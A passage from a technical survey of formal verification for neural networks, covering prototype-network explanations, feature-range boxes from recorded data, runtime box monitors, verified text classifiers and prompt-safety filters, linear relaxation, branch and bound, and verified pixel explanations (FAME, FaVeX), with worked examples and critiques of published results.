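PIP-Net also has a simplex method, named after the set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its explanations report shares, each for one patch and one prototype. If the reported shares at a patch add up to 0.8, no other prototype can have more than 0.2 there. The upper bound for an unreported prototype is the largest remainder over all patches.

Each of these bounds is correct, but the box does not enforce the constraint that the prototypes must divide the remainder between them. Suppose an image has only one patch, with 0.2 of its total unassigned, and three free prototypes each have a weight of 5 for the rival and 0 for the predicted class. The box allows all three to reach 0.2 at once, which gives a rival score of 3 × 0.2 × 5 = 3.0. In the network, their shares can total only 0.2, so they can add at most 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the rival's score.

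If the reported prototypes contribute 2.0 to the predicted class and 0 to the rival, the dominance test on the box fails by 1.0, even though the predicted class always leads by at least 1.0. With one patch, the exact worst case is easy to find because it assigns the whole remainder to the free prototype that most favours the rival over the predicted class.

Maximum pooling makes the calculation harder with several patches, because each patch can supply the maximum for a different prototype. If two patches each have 0.2 unassigned, the rival's score can reach 2.0. With three such patches, it can reach 3.0, and the box is exact again.

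The exact worst case then depends on which patch supplies which prototype. Two patches should not supply the same one, because pooling keeps only the larger share. If every patch has at least one free prototype that does not favour the predicted class, finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. Solving it still takes much more work than one pass over the weights, and the program would have to repeat that work for each rival as the explanation grows.

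With about five prototypes per class and many patches, each of a rival's prototypes can usually use a different patch. The box's limit is then far above the true one only when a few patches have much larger remainders than the rest. Suppose one patch has a remainder of 0.5, all the others have 0.05, and a rival has five free prototypes with a weight of 5 each. The box allows the rival 12.5, but the true limit is 5 × (0.5 + 4 × 0.05) = 3.5.

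### Results on flowers, pets and birds

Soria and colleagues trained one network of each kind on Oxford Flowers, Oxford Pets and CUB200, except ProtoPool, which they could train successfully only on CUB200. The table gives average explanation sizes, with relative sizes in brackets. Top-k and sparse-weight explanations consist of prototypes, so their relative size is a percentage of all prototypes. The other explanations consist of patch-prototype pairs, so theirs is a percentage of all possible pairs. The sign ≈ marks values calculated from the other published figures and the usual ten prototypes per class, or 768 for PIP-Net.

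| Network and method | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtoPNet accuracy** | 82.8% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| Top-k | 199 (19.5%) | 99 (26.6%) | 314 (≈15.7%) |
| **PIP-Net accuracy** | 80.5% | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Top-k | 135 (17.6%) | 131 (17.0%) | 18 (2.3%) |
| Sparse-weight | 103 (13.5%) | 30 (4.0%) | ≈216 (28.1%) |
| Simplex | 250 (0.2%) | 190 (0.1%) | ≈200–400 (0.2%) |
| **TesNet accuracy** | 81.9% | 93.2% | 86.8% |
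| Top-k | 295 (28.9%) | ≈16 (4.4%) | 58 (2.9%) |
| Triangle, with angles | 10,438 (64.0%) | ≈1,760 (9.7%) | timeout |
| Spherical cap | 187 (1.1%) | ≈580 (3.2%) | timeout |
| **Gaussian accuracy** | 72.8% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Top-k | 257 (25.2%) | 63 (17.1%) | 95 (4.7%) |
| Triangle | 1,022 (6.3%) | 1,215 (6.7%) | timeout |
| Hypersphere | 931 (5.7%) | 1,126 (6.2%) | timeout |

ProtoPool was 82.5% accurate on CUB200. Its top-k explanations averaged 67 prototypes and took 0.2 seconds. Explanations from the triangle method averaged 893 pairs and took 7.5 seconds, while those from the hypersphere method averaged 272 pairs and took 7.7 seconds.

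PIP-Net's sparse-weight method took less than 0.1 seconds on each Oxford dataset and 1.1 seconds on CUB200. Its simplex method took about 0.3 seconds on the Oxford datasets but 50 seconds on CUB200. The methods based on balls and caps were slower. The Gaussian hypersphere method averaged 157 seconds on Flowers and 142 on Pets, and TesNet's cap method averaged 69 seconds on Pets.

Sizes varied widely between images. PIP-Net's top-k explanations on CUB200 had a standard deviation of 38 prototypes, more than twice their average.

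Soria and colleagues write that PIP-Net had the smallest explanations and the fastest computation on all datasets, but their tables support both claims only for Flowers. On Pets, TesNet's top-k method was faster than PIP-Net's sparse-weight method (0.027 versus 0.076 seconds) and gave smaller explanations, using 4.4% of its 370 prototypes, or about 16, versus PIP-Net's 30. On CUB200, PIP-Net had the smallest explanations, but ProtoPool was the fastest.

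PIP-Net's guaranteed explanations are still longer than the ones it was designed to show. Nauta and colleagues counted the prototypes with a similarity above 0.1 and a positive weight for some class, and found an average of 10 per image on CUB200 and 4 on Pets. The shortest guaranteed explanations in the follow-up averaged 18 and 30 prototypes respectively, although these came from separately trained networks.

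### Do sparse, non-negative heads help?

Soria and colleagues conclude from these results that sparse, non-negative heads are inherently better suited to formal verification. The sparse-weight method gives some support for this, because it can fix the predicted class's score after reporting only a few prototypes. It worked well on the Oxford datasets, but on CUB200 it needed about 216 prototypes where top-k needed 18.

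Non-negative weights alone cannot help the dominance test, because adding a large enough constant to every weight in any linear head makes all the weights non-negative without changing the margins.

With its usual starting weights, ProtoPNet's head is equivalent to a sparse one. Adding 0.5 to every weight changes 1 to 1.5 for each prototype's own class and −0.5 to 0 for the others. With 200 classes, 99.5% of the weights are then zero, slightly more than in PIP-Net's head. Training changes these weights, so a finished ProtoPNet will not match this pattern exactly, but the form of the head is still unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two networks.

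PIP-Net's activations are a more likely explanation, because they cannot exceed 1 and a clearly visible prototype should already be close to that limit. Assuming that every unreported activation is 1 is therefore crude but sometimes good enough. For ProtoPNet, the highest possible similarity is log(1/ε), which is 9.2 if ε is 0.0001, while a patch at distance 1 from a prototype has a similarity of only 0.69. Assuming the maximum there would give rivals scores far above anything they are likely to reach. PIP-Net's training also pushes most activations towards 0, which helps top-k once it has listed the prototypes that are present. This explanation fits the 18 prototypes on CUB200 but does not account for the more than 130 that top-k needed on the other two datasets.

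Soria and colleagues warn that the number of prototypes and the size of the patch grid also affect explanation length, and they prefer relative size for comparing networks. But relative size can mislead, because many of PIP-Net's 768 prototypes have zero weight for every class and cannot affect any prediction, yet still count towards the total. In Nauta and colleagues' Pets network, only 172 prototypes had a positive weight. If the follow-up's network had a similar number, its 30 prototypes would be about 17% of the useful ones, compared with 4% of all 768.

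Relative size also makes networks with many prototypes look better when explanations consist of pairs. An explanation with one pair per patch has a relative size of 1 divided by the number of prototypes, which is 0.13% for PIP-Net and 0.27% for a ProtoPNet with 370 prototypes. On Pets, even the shortest such explanation from ProtoPNet would therefore look worse than PIP-Net's average of 0.1%.

The patch grids also differed. Nauta and colleagues used 26 × 26 patches with this encoder, but the follow-up's percentages imply a grid of roughly 165 to 217 patches. At one pair per patch, the original grid would need 676 pairs, far more than the averages of 190 and 250. ProtoPool's percentages imply only about nine patches and 220 prototypes, compared with 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes in the usual ProtoPNet for CUB200. This difference alone could account for much of ProtoPool's advantage over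 ProtoPNet in the number of pairs.

The follow-up measured all the networks without pruning, which removes or merges prototypes after training. Pruning would shorten explanations by different amounts for different networks. A better test of the claim would be to train the same network several times with and without the sparse, non-negative head, keeping the encoder, grid and number of prototypes fixed.

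## Feature ranges taken from recorded data in driving and text classifiers

In the prototype networks, the intervals follow from facts about a single image, but they can also come from recorded examples. An engineer runs the network on thousands of known inputs and uses the lowest and highest recorded values of each hidden feature as its bounds. A program then verifies only the layers after those features, so, as with the prototype networks, it doesn't have to analyse the encoder.

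The check guarantees the required output property only for inputs whose features lie in the box. Nothing shows in advance that a new input's features will lie there. In the first section's three-class example, recordings with h_1 between 2 and 4 would give a box in which A always wins, but C would win for a new input with features (6, 0).

If a new input and the N recorded ones are independent draws from the same source, the new one exceeds the recorded maximum of a given feature with probability at most 1/(N + 1), and falls below the minimum with probability at most 1/(N + 1). With n features, the chance that it falls outside the box is therefore at most 2n/(N + 1), or about 1% for 100 features and 20,000 recordings. This bound does not apply when the new input comes from a different source, or when the inputs are consecutive video frames, which are nearly copies of one another and so are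 not independent.

### A steering network for cars

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examine a network that Audi developed as a standby system. The network computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. Among other properties, they wanted to prove that it never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

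The condition "the road bends to the right" cannot be written as limits on pixel values, so Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to detect right bends from the driving network's hidden features near the output. The verifier searches the region of feature values taken from recorded data for a vector that the second network classifies as a right bend and that makes the driving network steer far left. If no such vector exists, the driving network never steers far left on a right bend for any input whose features lie in the region, provided that the second network recognises right bends correctly.

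The recordings came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues used recorded ranges because bounds that hold for every possible image always led to unrealistic counterexamples, such as images without texture.

The recorded box was often still too large, so the lowest and highest differences between neighbouring features were sometimes recorded too. Suppose h_1 and h_2 both range over [0, 1] but never differ by more than 0.2, and the margin is h_1 − h_2 + 0.5. The smallest margin is −0.5 on the box but 0.3 when the limit on the difference is included. With such limits, the region is no longer a box, and finding the exact smallest margin requires a linear program even for a linear head.

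The verified part of Audi's network was nonlinear, with ReLU units and batch normalisation, so Cheng and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver. They proved that the network never steers far left in a right bend, but could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there. They suspect that the network itself is the cause.

For some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the second network did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the steering network discards information it does not need before the last layers. A proof that starts from the features cannot include a condition they no longer encode.

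The second network's mistakes also weaken the proof. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and the second network misses it, and say the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This figure can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is. If 10% of images show right bends and the second network misses 5% of those, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof does not cover 5% of right-bend images.

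While the car is driving, a monitor compares the features with the recorded limits and warns when a value falls outside them. A warning means that the proof does not apply, though the steering may still be correct. A simpler monitor could check the output directly and warn whenever the second network reports a right bend and the first steers far left. The proof shows before the drive that this simpler monitor will never warn while the features stay within their limits.

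### What a box monitor detects

Box monitors are also useful without a proof. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) use them to detect images from classes the network never learned. For each class, they collect the features of correctly classified training images, cluster them and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new image's features lie in one of the predicted class's boxes, and otherwise reports "do not know". If it checks several layers, the features must pass this test at every one.

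They tested this on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and then showed it all of them. They present the detection and false-alarm rates only as charts, but describe several clear patterns:

- Watching more layers produced more warnings on the digits, and most of the additional warnings were correct.
- Adding the test images of known classes to the monitor's data removed the false alarms, often with hardly any loss of detection. This simulates a monitor with enough data, since a box always accepts the examples used to draw it.
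- With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to avoid all false alarms.
- The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for reliable boxes, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

Checking an image took less than a millisecond. On the digits, boxes in four layers detected more unknown images, with fewer false alarms, than a more precise shape in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chooses boxes over more complex shapes because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

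A monitor's acceptance is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Henzinger and colleagues point out that an unknown image can produce features inside a box, in which case the monitor accepts a wrong prediction. They do not verify the layers after the box. If the monitored features feed a linear head, however, the dominance test can show exactly whether a class wins throughout its box. A box that is enlarged to avoid false alarms needs to be tested again.

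### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of a small change in every pixel, so in *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) generate variants of a sentence, turn each into a vector with an existing language model, and draw a box around the vectors. Before drawing the box, they rotate the axes to match the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box smaller.

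One of the two text classifiers recognises questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, which it may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions. Each takes a vector of 30 numbers and has a hidden layer of 128 units before its two outputs. The hidden layer makes the verified part nonlinear, so each box needs a separate verifier.

The table compares four kinds of box. The middle column shows how many automatically generated variants fall inside some box, and the last column shows how many boxes ERAN could verify. Each cell gives the result for the robot questions first, then the result for the medical questions.

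| Boxes | Variants inside | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes reaching 0.005 from each sentence | 1.95% / 0.09% | 88.67% / 97.86% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 from each sentence | 38.47% / 28.49% | 0.00% / 5.00% |
| Boxes around generated variants | 47.67% / 28.74% | 1.80% / 50.09% |
| One box for the whole class, cut back to exclude known sentences of the other class | 50.91% / 37.13% | 0.00% / 0.00% |

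The smallest cubes are easy to prove but contain almost no new sentences. Boxes around variants do better than cubes of similar size, especially on medical questions. Casadio and colleagues then trained the networks on the worst vectors a search found inside these boxes. With the more precise verifier Marabou, the share proved rose from 11.69% to 45.12% for robot questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for medical ones.

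Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as the share of new sentences inside verified boxes, but the calculation counts every box, verified or not. The share inside verified boxes must be smaller, unless the other boxes contain no additional sentences. The new sentences are also variants produced by programs that introduce typos, change words or rephrase sentences, and some of the same programs were used to draw the boxes. The share may therefore be lower for questions rephrased by people.

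A box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask about the speaker's identity. If its vector lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. Shrinking the box removes known sentences of the other class but cannot remove those nobody has collected.

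Part of the difficulty comes from the shape of the regions. Zonotopes, unlike boxes, can represent features that rise and fall together. When the verifier CORA used zonotopes instead of boxes, the share of medical regions it proved rose from 29.10% to 55.73%. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which presents a framework for fairness certificates, also uses zonotopes to represent sets of perturbed embeddings.

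### Substitutions from an explicit list

When the permitted changes are listed, a person can tell which sentences the guarantee covers. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows a limited number of synonyms from a database, or typos that replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

Huang and colleagues enclose the resulting word vectors in a simplex rather than a box, which would allow every word to change at once. The simplex's corners are the original sentence and each version with one word substituted. To cover up to δ substitutions, they move the other corners δ times as far from the original.

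Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with a synonym that raises a first-layer neuron's value by 1. With three substitutions allowed, the box permits an increase of 10, while the simplex gives the correct limit of 3. The simplex can also be loose. If one synonym raises the value by 5 and the other nine by 1 each, the simplex gives 3 × 5 = 15, the box gives 14, and the true limit is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Adding the δ largest effects, one per word, would give the exact bound for any linear neuron with little extra computation.

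Huang and colleagues use IBP from the first layer of a small convolutional network onward and bound each final logit separately. The verified part is nonlinear and the result is not exact, but the list of permitted sentences is finite, so they could also check every one when few substitutions were allowed. The table shows their results for film reviews with up to three changes. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, accuracy under an automated attack, and accuracy when a review counts as correct only if its prediction stays correct under every permitted change.

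| Training | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% / 36.5% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 71.3% / 69.8% |
| On attacked sentences | 79.0% / 74.9% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 76.8% / 74.6% |
| With IBP | 74.2% / 73.1% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 77.2% / 76.5% |

After training on attacked sentences, the network seemed to withstand typos, but checking every permitted version of each sentence showed that most of this robustness was false. With up to three typos allowed, one sentence can have 1,436,026 versions to check, while interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only the equivalent of two passes through the network.

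Using word vectors that place synonyms closer together also raised the share of examples IBP could verify by up to 33.2%. The synonym list still leaves out most ways of rephrasing a sentence, and the guarantee is less meaningful if the listed words are poor synonyms.

### Safety filters for language models

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied recorded boxes to filters that detect harmful prompts. They trained three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the last hidden vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts. As in Casadio and colleagues' work, they rotated the axes to fit the data. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

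The verified part is linear. The filter computes w·h + b, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Since the sigmoid is increasing, this is a dominance test with a single margin:

w·h + b − ln(τ/(1 − τ))

The worst-case vector gives an exact answer without a solver. Kezins and colleagues tried both one box and several smaller boxes around clusters, and every configuration failed for all three filters. They conclude that none of the filters is guaranteed to detect harmful prompts.

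The failures are weaker evidence than this suggests, because some of the prompts used to draw the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in the study. A box around all the prompts had to fail because it included these misclassified ones, and running the filter on the prompts would have revealed the same problem. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by leaving out misclassified examples.

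Leaving them out would create a different problem, because the test could then pass or fail for the same filter and prompts depending on how the box is oriented. With a linear head, any weighted average of vectors that score above the threshold also scores above it. If every recorded prompt passes, a failure can therefore occur only in parts of the box outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the recorded vectors. How far the box extends beyond the hull depends on its orientation. If one axis points along w, the lowest score in the box equals the lowest recorded score, so the test passes exactly when all the recorded prompts do.

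The boxes also missed many new harmful prompts. In a test with boxes built from 9,900 prompts, the single box for Llama contained only 23% of 100 new ones. GPT-2's contained 83%, but its precision was only 56%, so it also contained many harmless prompts. Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's result to the larger model spreading out its representations of harm.

The number of features may be enough to explain how many new prompts fall outside the box. A new vector falls outside if any one of its features is out of range, which becomes more likely as the number of features grows. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features and the smallest GPT-2 has 768, so the formula 2n/(N + 1) allows up to 83% and 16% of new prompts to fall outside, and the observed shares were 77% and 17%. The formula is only a guide here, because the rotation was fitted to the recorded prompts.

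Kezins and colleagues also fit Gaussian distributions to the hidden vectors and calculate what fraction of each distribution scores above the threshold. The table compares that fraction with the share of 100 harmful prompts that each filter detected at the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms.

| Filter | Detected among 100 prompts | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
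| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |

The fitted distributions may be inaccurate, or the 100 prompts may be unrepresentative. Counting how many of the 10,000 recorded prompts score above the threshold would help to decide between these explanations without assuming a distribution. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises its estimate to 100%, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 70.5% because it flags many more harmless prompts.

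## When the head has more than one layer

Audi's steering network and the classifiers of robot and medical questions have ReLU units between the bounded features and the outputs. The margin over a rival is then not a weighted sum of the features, so the sign of a weight doesn't show which end of an interval is worse. Checking only combinations of interval endpoints can miss the worst case. Propagating intervals through the extra layer can give a lower margin than any feature values within the bounds would produce.

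### Two heads with one feature

Suppose the head receives a single feature h between −1 and 1 and has two hidden units, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). A's margin over its only rival is

ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) − 0.25

For any h, one unit is zero and the other equals |h|, so the margin is |h| − 0.25. The margin is 0.75 at both ends of the interval but −0.25 at h = 0. A test that checks only the ends is unsound because it passes even though the rival wins whenever h is between −0.25 and 0.25.

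A safer method applies IBP to the hidden units and then runs the dominance test on the last layer, which is still linear. Both hidden units lie in [0, 1], so the smallest margin is 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the test correctly fails.

Now reverse the signs and change the constant:

1.5 − ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h)

This margin is 1.5 − |h|, so A always leads by at least 0.5. IBP gives the hidden units the same intervals as before, but the dominance test now sets both units to 1, computes a smallest margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and fails. The test is still sound, but it fails needlessly here, because both units could equal 1 only if h were 1 and −1 at the same time.

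Checking the ends gives the right answer for this margin because the margin is concave, and a concave function on a box has its minimum at a corner. With one hidden layer, the margin is concave whenever no ReLU has a positive weight in it. But with many features, there are too many corners to check, and the sign rule no longer identifies the corner where the minimum occurs.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

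Linear relaxation avoids this needless failure by keeping track of how each hidden unit depends on the features. Suppose a unit's input a lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Two kinds of straight line then enclose ReLU(a):

- The line u(a − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve, is never below it.
- Any line αa with a slope α between 0 and 1 is never above it.

If the unit has a negative weight in the margin, a higher output reduces A's margin, so the method replaces the unit with the upper line. If the weight is positive, it uses a lower line. A unit whose input cannot change sign is already linear and needs no replacement.

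In the margin 1.5 − ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), both weights are negative. The upper lines are (h + 1)/2 and (1 − h)/2, so the margin is at least

1.5 − (h + 1)/2 − (1 − h)/2 = 0.5

The two occurrences of h cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods of this kind, make the same replacement in deeper networks, working backwards from the output. At each layer, they take a linear function of that layer's outputs, use the signs of its coefficients to choose the lines, and multiply through the weights to get a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. When they reach the features, the worst-case rule from the dominance test gives the function's smallest value over the box. If the head has no hidden layer, the procedure is the same as the dominance test.

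The lines depend on l and u, so the method first needs an interval for every hidden unit's input. Either IBP or a separate backward pass for each unit can supply these intervals.

The choice of lower slopes also affects how tight the bound is. In the margin ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) − 0.25, equal slopes for both units give the exact minimum of −0.25. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives h − 0.25, whose minimum of −1.25 is worse than the result from plain intervals. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

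Even the best slopes are not always enough. Take the margin

0.6 − ReLU(h) + 2 × ReLU(h − 0.5)

A's margin falls from 0.6 at h = 0 to 0.1 at h = 0.5, then rises back to 0.6 at h = 1. A always leads, but no choice of slope brings the lower bound on the margin above −0.15. The table compares the smallest margin each method finds.

| Margin | True minimum | Ends only | Intervals | Best linear relaxation |
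|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) − 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 − ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 − ReLU(h) + 2 × ReLU(h − 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.15 |

### Why an exact answer can take exponential time

Deciding whether a rival can match the predicted class's score somewhere in the box is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer and one rival. This is because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

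To encode a formula, let each variable be a feature in [0, 1], where 1 means true and 0 means false. The margin is a sum of two kinds of terms:

- Each clause adds a ReLU that is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(x_2 − x_1 − x_3).
- Each variable adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

No term is negative, so the margin is zero only where every feature is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. This means class A stays strictly ahead throughout the box exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast exact test for such heads would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

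Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas in a similar way. Half of the formulas have a solution. Since the organisers know the right answers in advance, these networks can expose bugs in verification programs.

The problem is no harder than NP because only the ReLUs make the margin nonlinear. Once we know which units are active, the margin is linear again and a linear program can quickly find its minimum. But n undecided units allow up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units.

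### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound avoids checking most of these combinations. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a version that keeps a list of open cases, starting with the whole problem. It handles each case as follows:

- It searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.
- It computes a lower bound on the margin, usually by linear relaxation, and closes the case if the bound is positive.
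- If the bound is not positive, it picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign and splits the case in two, one for each sign.

Each split makes one ReLU linear in both new cases, so the bounds improve as the search goes on. When no open case remains, the program has proved that the predicted class stays ahead.

Splitting once, on the sign of h, is enough to prove that the margin 0.6 − ReLU(h) + 2 × ReLU(h − 0.5) is always positive, so A stays ahead. If h is negative, both units output zero and the margin is 0.6. If h is zero or more, ReLU(h) equals h. Since ReLU(h − 0.5) is at least 0.5 × (h − 0.5), the margin is then at least 0.6 − h + (h − 0.5) = 0.1.

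A program can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a ReLU. De Palma and colleagues prefer ReLU splitting because it works better when there are many inputs, as in images.

Every split can double the number of open cases, so practical programs have a time limit and return "unknown" when they reach it. Branch and bound is therefore complete only when it runs without a time limit.

### Freeing pixels in batches with FAME

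*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear relaxation to find abductive explanations for deep image classifiers. The method frees as many pixels as it can, and each free pixel may vary by up to ε.

For each rival, CROWN gives a linear function of the pixels that is never above the margin. Its value at the original image is the budget for that rival. Freeing a pixel has a cost for each rival, which is the most that changing this pixel by up to ε can lower the linear function. FAME can free a set of pixels together if their costs add up to no more than the budget for every rival. (The sum should really stay below the budget, since Boumazouza and colleagues require a positive margin and this rule allows a tie.)

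Adding up the pixels' effects matters because two pixels may each be harmless alone but change the class together. Testing each pixel separately and then freeing all those that pass would therefore be unsound.

The calculation resembles the one for two-class linear models, but with one budget per rival instead of a single margin. The amount each pixel uses from these budgets now comes from a lower bound on the margin, so a pixel that exceeds a budget may still be irrelevant to the prediction.

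Finding the largest set of pixels to free is NP-hard, as it is for a linear model with several rivals, so FAME uses a greedy rule. For each pixel, it computes the share of each rival's budget that freeing the pixel would use, and takes the largest of these shares. It then frees the pixel whose largest share is smallest, and repeats as long as the budgets allow.

The earlier example with rivals B and C shows how this rule can go wrong. Both budgets are 7. Freeing feature 1 uses 6 of the budget for B and none of the budget for C, freeing feature 2 uses none for B and 6 for C, and freeing feature 3 uses 5 of each. The largest share of either budget is therefore 6/7 for feature 1, 6/7 for feature 2 and 5/7 for feature 3, so the greedy rule frees feature 3 first. It then has no room for either of the others, which leaves two facts in the explanation. Freeing features 1 and 2 instead would leave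 only one.

### Narrowing the region step by step

A linear bound is valid only for the region over which CROWN computed it. If every pixel may vary, the bounds can be so loose that some budget is negative, and FAME cannot free anything. To get tighter bounds, Boumazouza and colleagues consider a region in which any pixels may vary, but at most m at once. The resulting bounds can justify freeing any set of up to m pixels.

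FAME tries every value of m and keeps the largest set of pixels it can free. It then recomputes the bounds for a region in which those pixels vary along with up to m others, and repeats until it makes no more progress. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels by binary search, using CROWN as the verifier.

Two details of the published pseudocode could break the guarantee. It checks that the set of freed pixels has at most m pixels before adding another, so the set can reach m + 1 pixels, one more than the bounds cover. Each round also resets the total cost to zero, although pixels freed in earlier rounds still vary and use part of every budget. The code used in the experiments may handle both correctly. A final CROWN run that passes with the whole set free would confirm the guarantee for a given image.

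Boumazouza and colleagues compare FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that frees pixels in a chosen order and calls the exact solver Marabou to check them. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST digits with ε = 0.05 and on German traffic signs with ε = 0.01. The averages exclude images that the networks classify robustly when every pixel varies. Each cell gives the number of pixels in the explanation and the time in seconds.

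| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, refined | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 | 448 in 0.4 | 225 in 8.8 | 224 in 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 | 190 in 0.5 | 122 in 5.6 | 114 in 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 | 243 in 1.0 | 333 in 5.3 | 333 in 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 | 379 in 1.4 | 322 in 7.4 | 322 in 138.1 |

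Refined FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on the convolutional network for signs. Boumazouza and colleagues write that refined FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected network for signs they contain 19 more pixels than VeriX+'s.

The one-round result for that network is also odd because the average explanation grows from 243 pixels to 333, even though refinement can only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images, or one of them may be wrong.

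The greedy rule produces explanations nearly as short as those from solving each round exactly as an integer program. In a single round, its explanations averaged 6 to 9 pixels longer, and it ran 9 to 12 times as fast. After refinement, the greedy explanations for the digit networks were slightly shorter than the integer program's, because the best choice in each round doesn't always lead to the best final result.

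The last column of the table measures how much the linear bounds miss. VeriX+ starts from FAME's explanation and uses the exact solver to free any pixels that FAME kept unnecessarily. It freed about nine pixels on the convolutional network for digits and fewer than one on average on the other three. FAME's explanations are therefore close to ones with no redundant pixels, although other explanations of the same image may be much shorter.

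### Explanations when the verifier runs out of time

De Palma and colleagues keep branch and bound throughout the search for an explanation and reduce the computation needed to run it many times. Their method, FaVeX, first tries to free large batches of pixels by binary search. Once a single pixel fails its test, FaVeX tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

Successive tests are nearly identical, so FaVeX also reuses earlier work. It starts branch and bound from the cases the previous test ended with. When it looks for a counterexample, it begins with the most harmful image from the previous search and changes only the newly added pixels.

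The table gives the average time in seconds per explanation on small fully connected networks. All three methods use the same verifier and produce explanations of the same length.

| Images and number of ReLUs | One pixel at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| Traffic signs, 20 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| Digits, 100 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| Traffic signs, 100 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
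| CIFAR-10, 100 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

The restricted search for counterexamples accounts for much of this gain. On traffic signs with 100 ReLUs, reusing earlier cases cut the binary-search time from 477 to 275 seconds, and adding the restricted search cut it to 55.

For a larger convolutional network, with about 230,000 ReLUs, a standard explanation took four hours per digit and seven hours per CIFAR-10 photograph. The verifier found no counterexamples, so each pixel in the explanation was included only because a test timed out.

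De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of explanation that separates the pixels into three groups. The verifier proves that the predicted class stays the same when the pixels in one group vary, finds a counterexample for each pixel in another, and leaves the rest undecided. The undecided pixels continue to vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

With this change, the average time for the large network fell to 74 minutes per digit and 109 minutes per photograph. The average explanation of a digit had 457 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were undecided. These averages come from only three images per dataset. The explanations covered more than half of each digit's 784 pixels, so they would be of little use without the division into groups.

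In this kind of explanation, a counterexample for one feature may depend on other features varying too. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine features, the verifier proves that the class is safe when features 1 to 5 and 8 vary. The new procedure still lists feature 8 as having a counterexample, because it also lets the undecided feature 7 vary. This contradicts the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to add any listed feature to the safe group. The guarantee for features 1 to 5 still holds, but the counterexample does not show that feature 8 matters when feature 7 is fixed.

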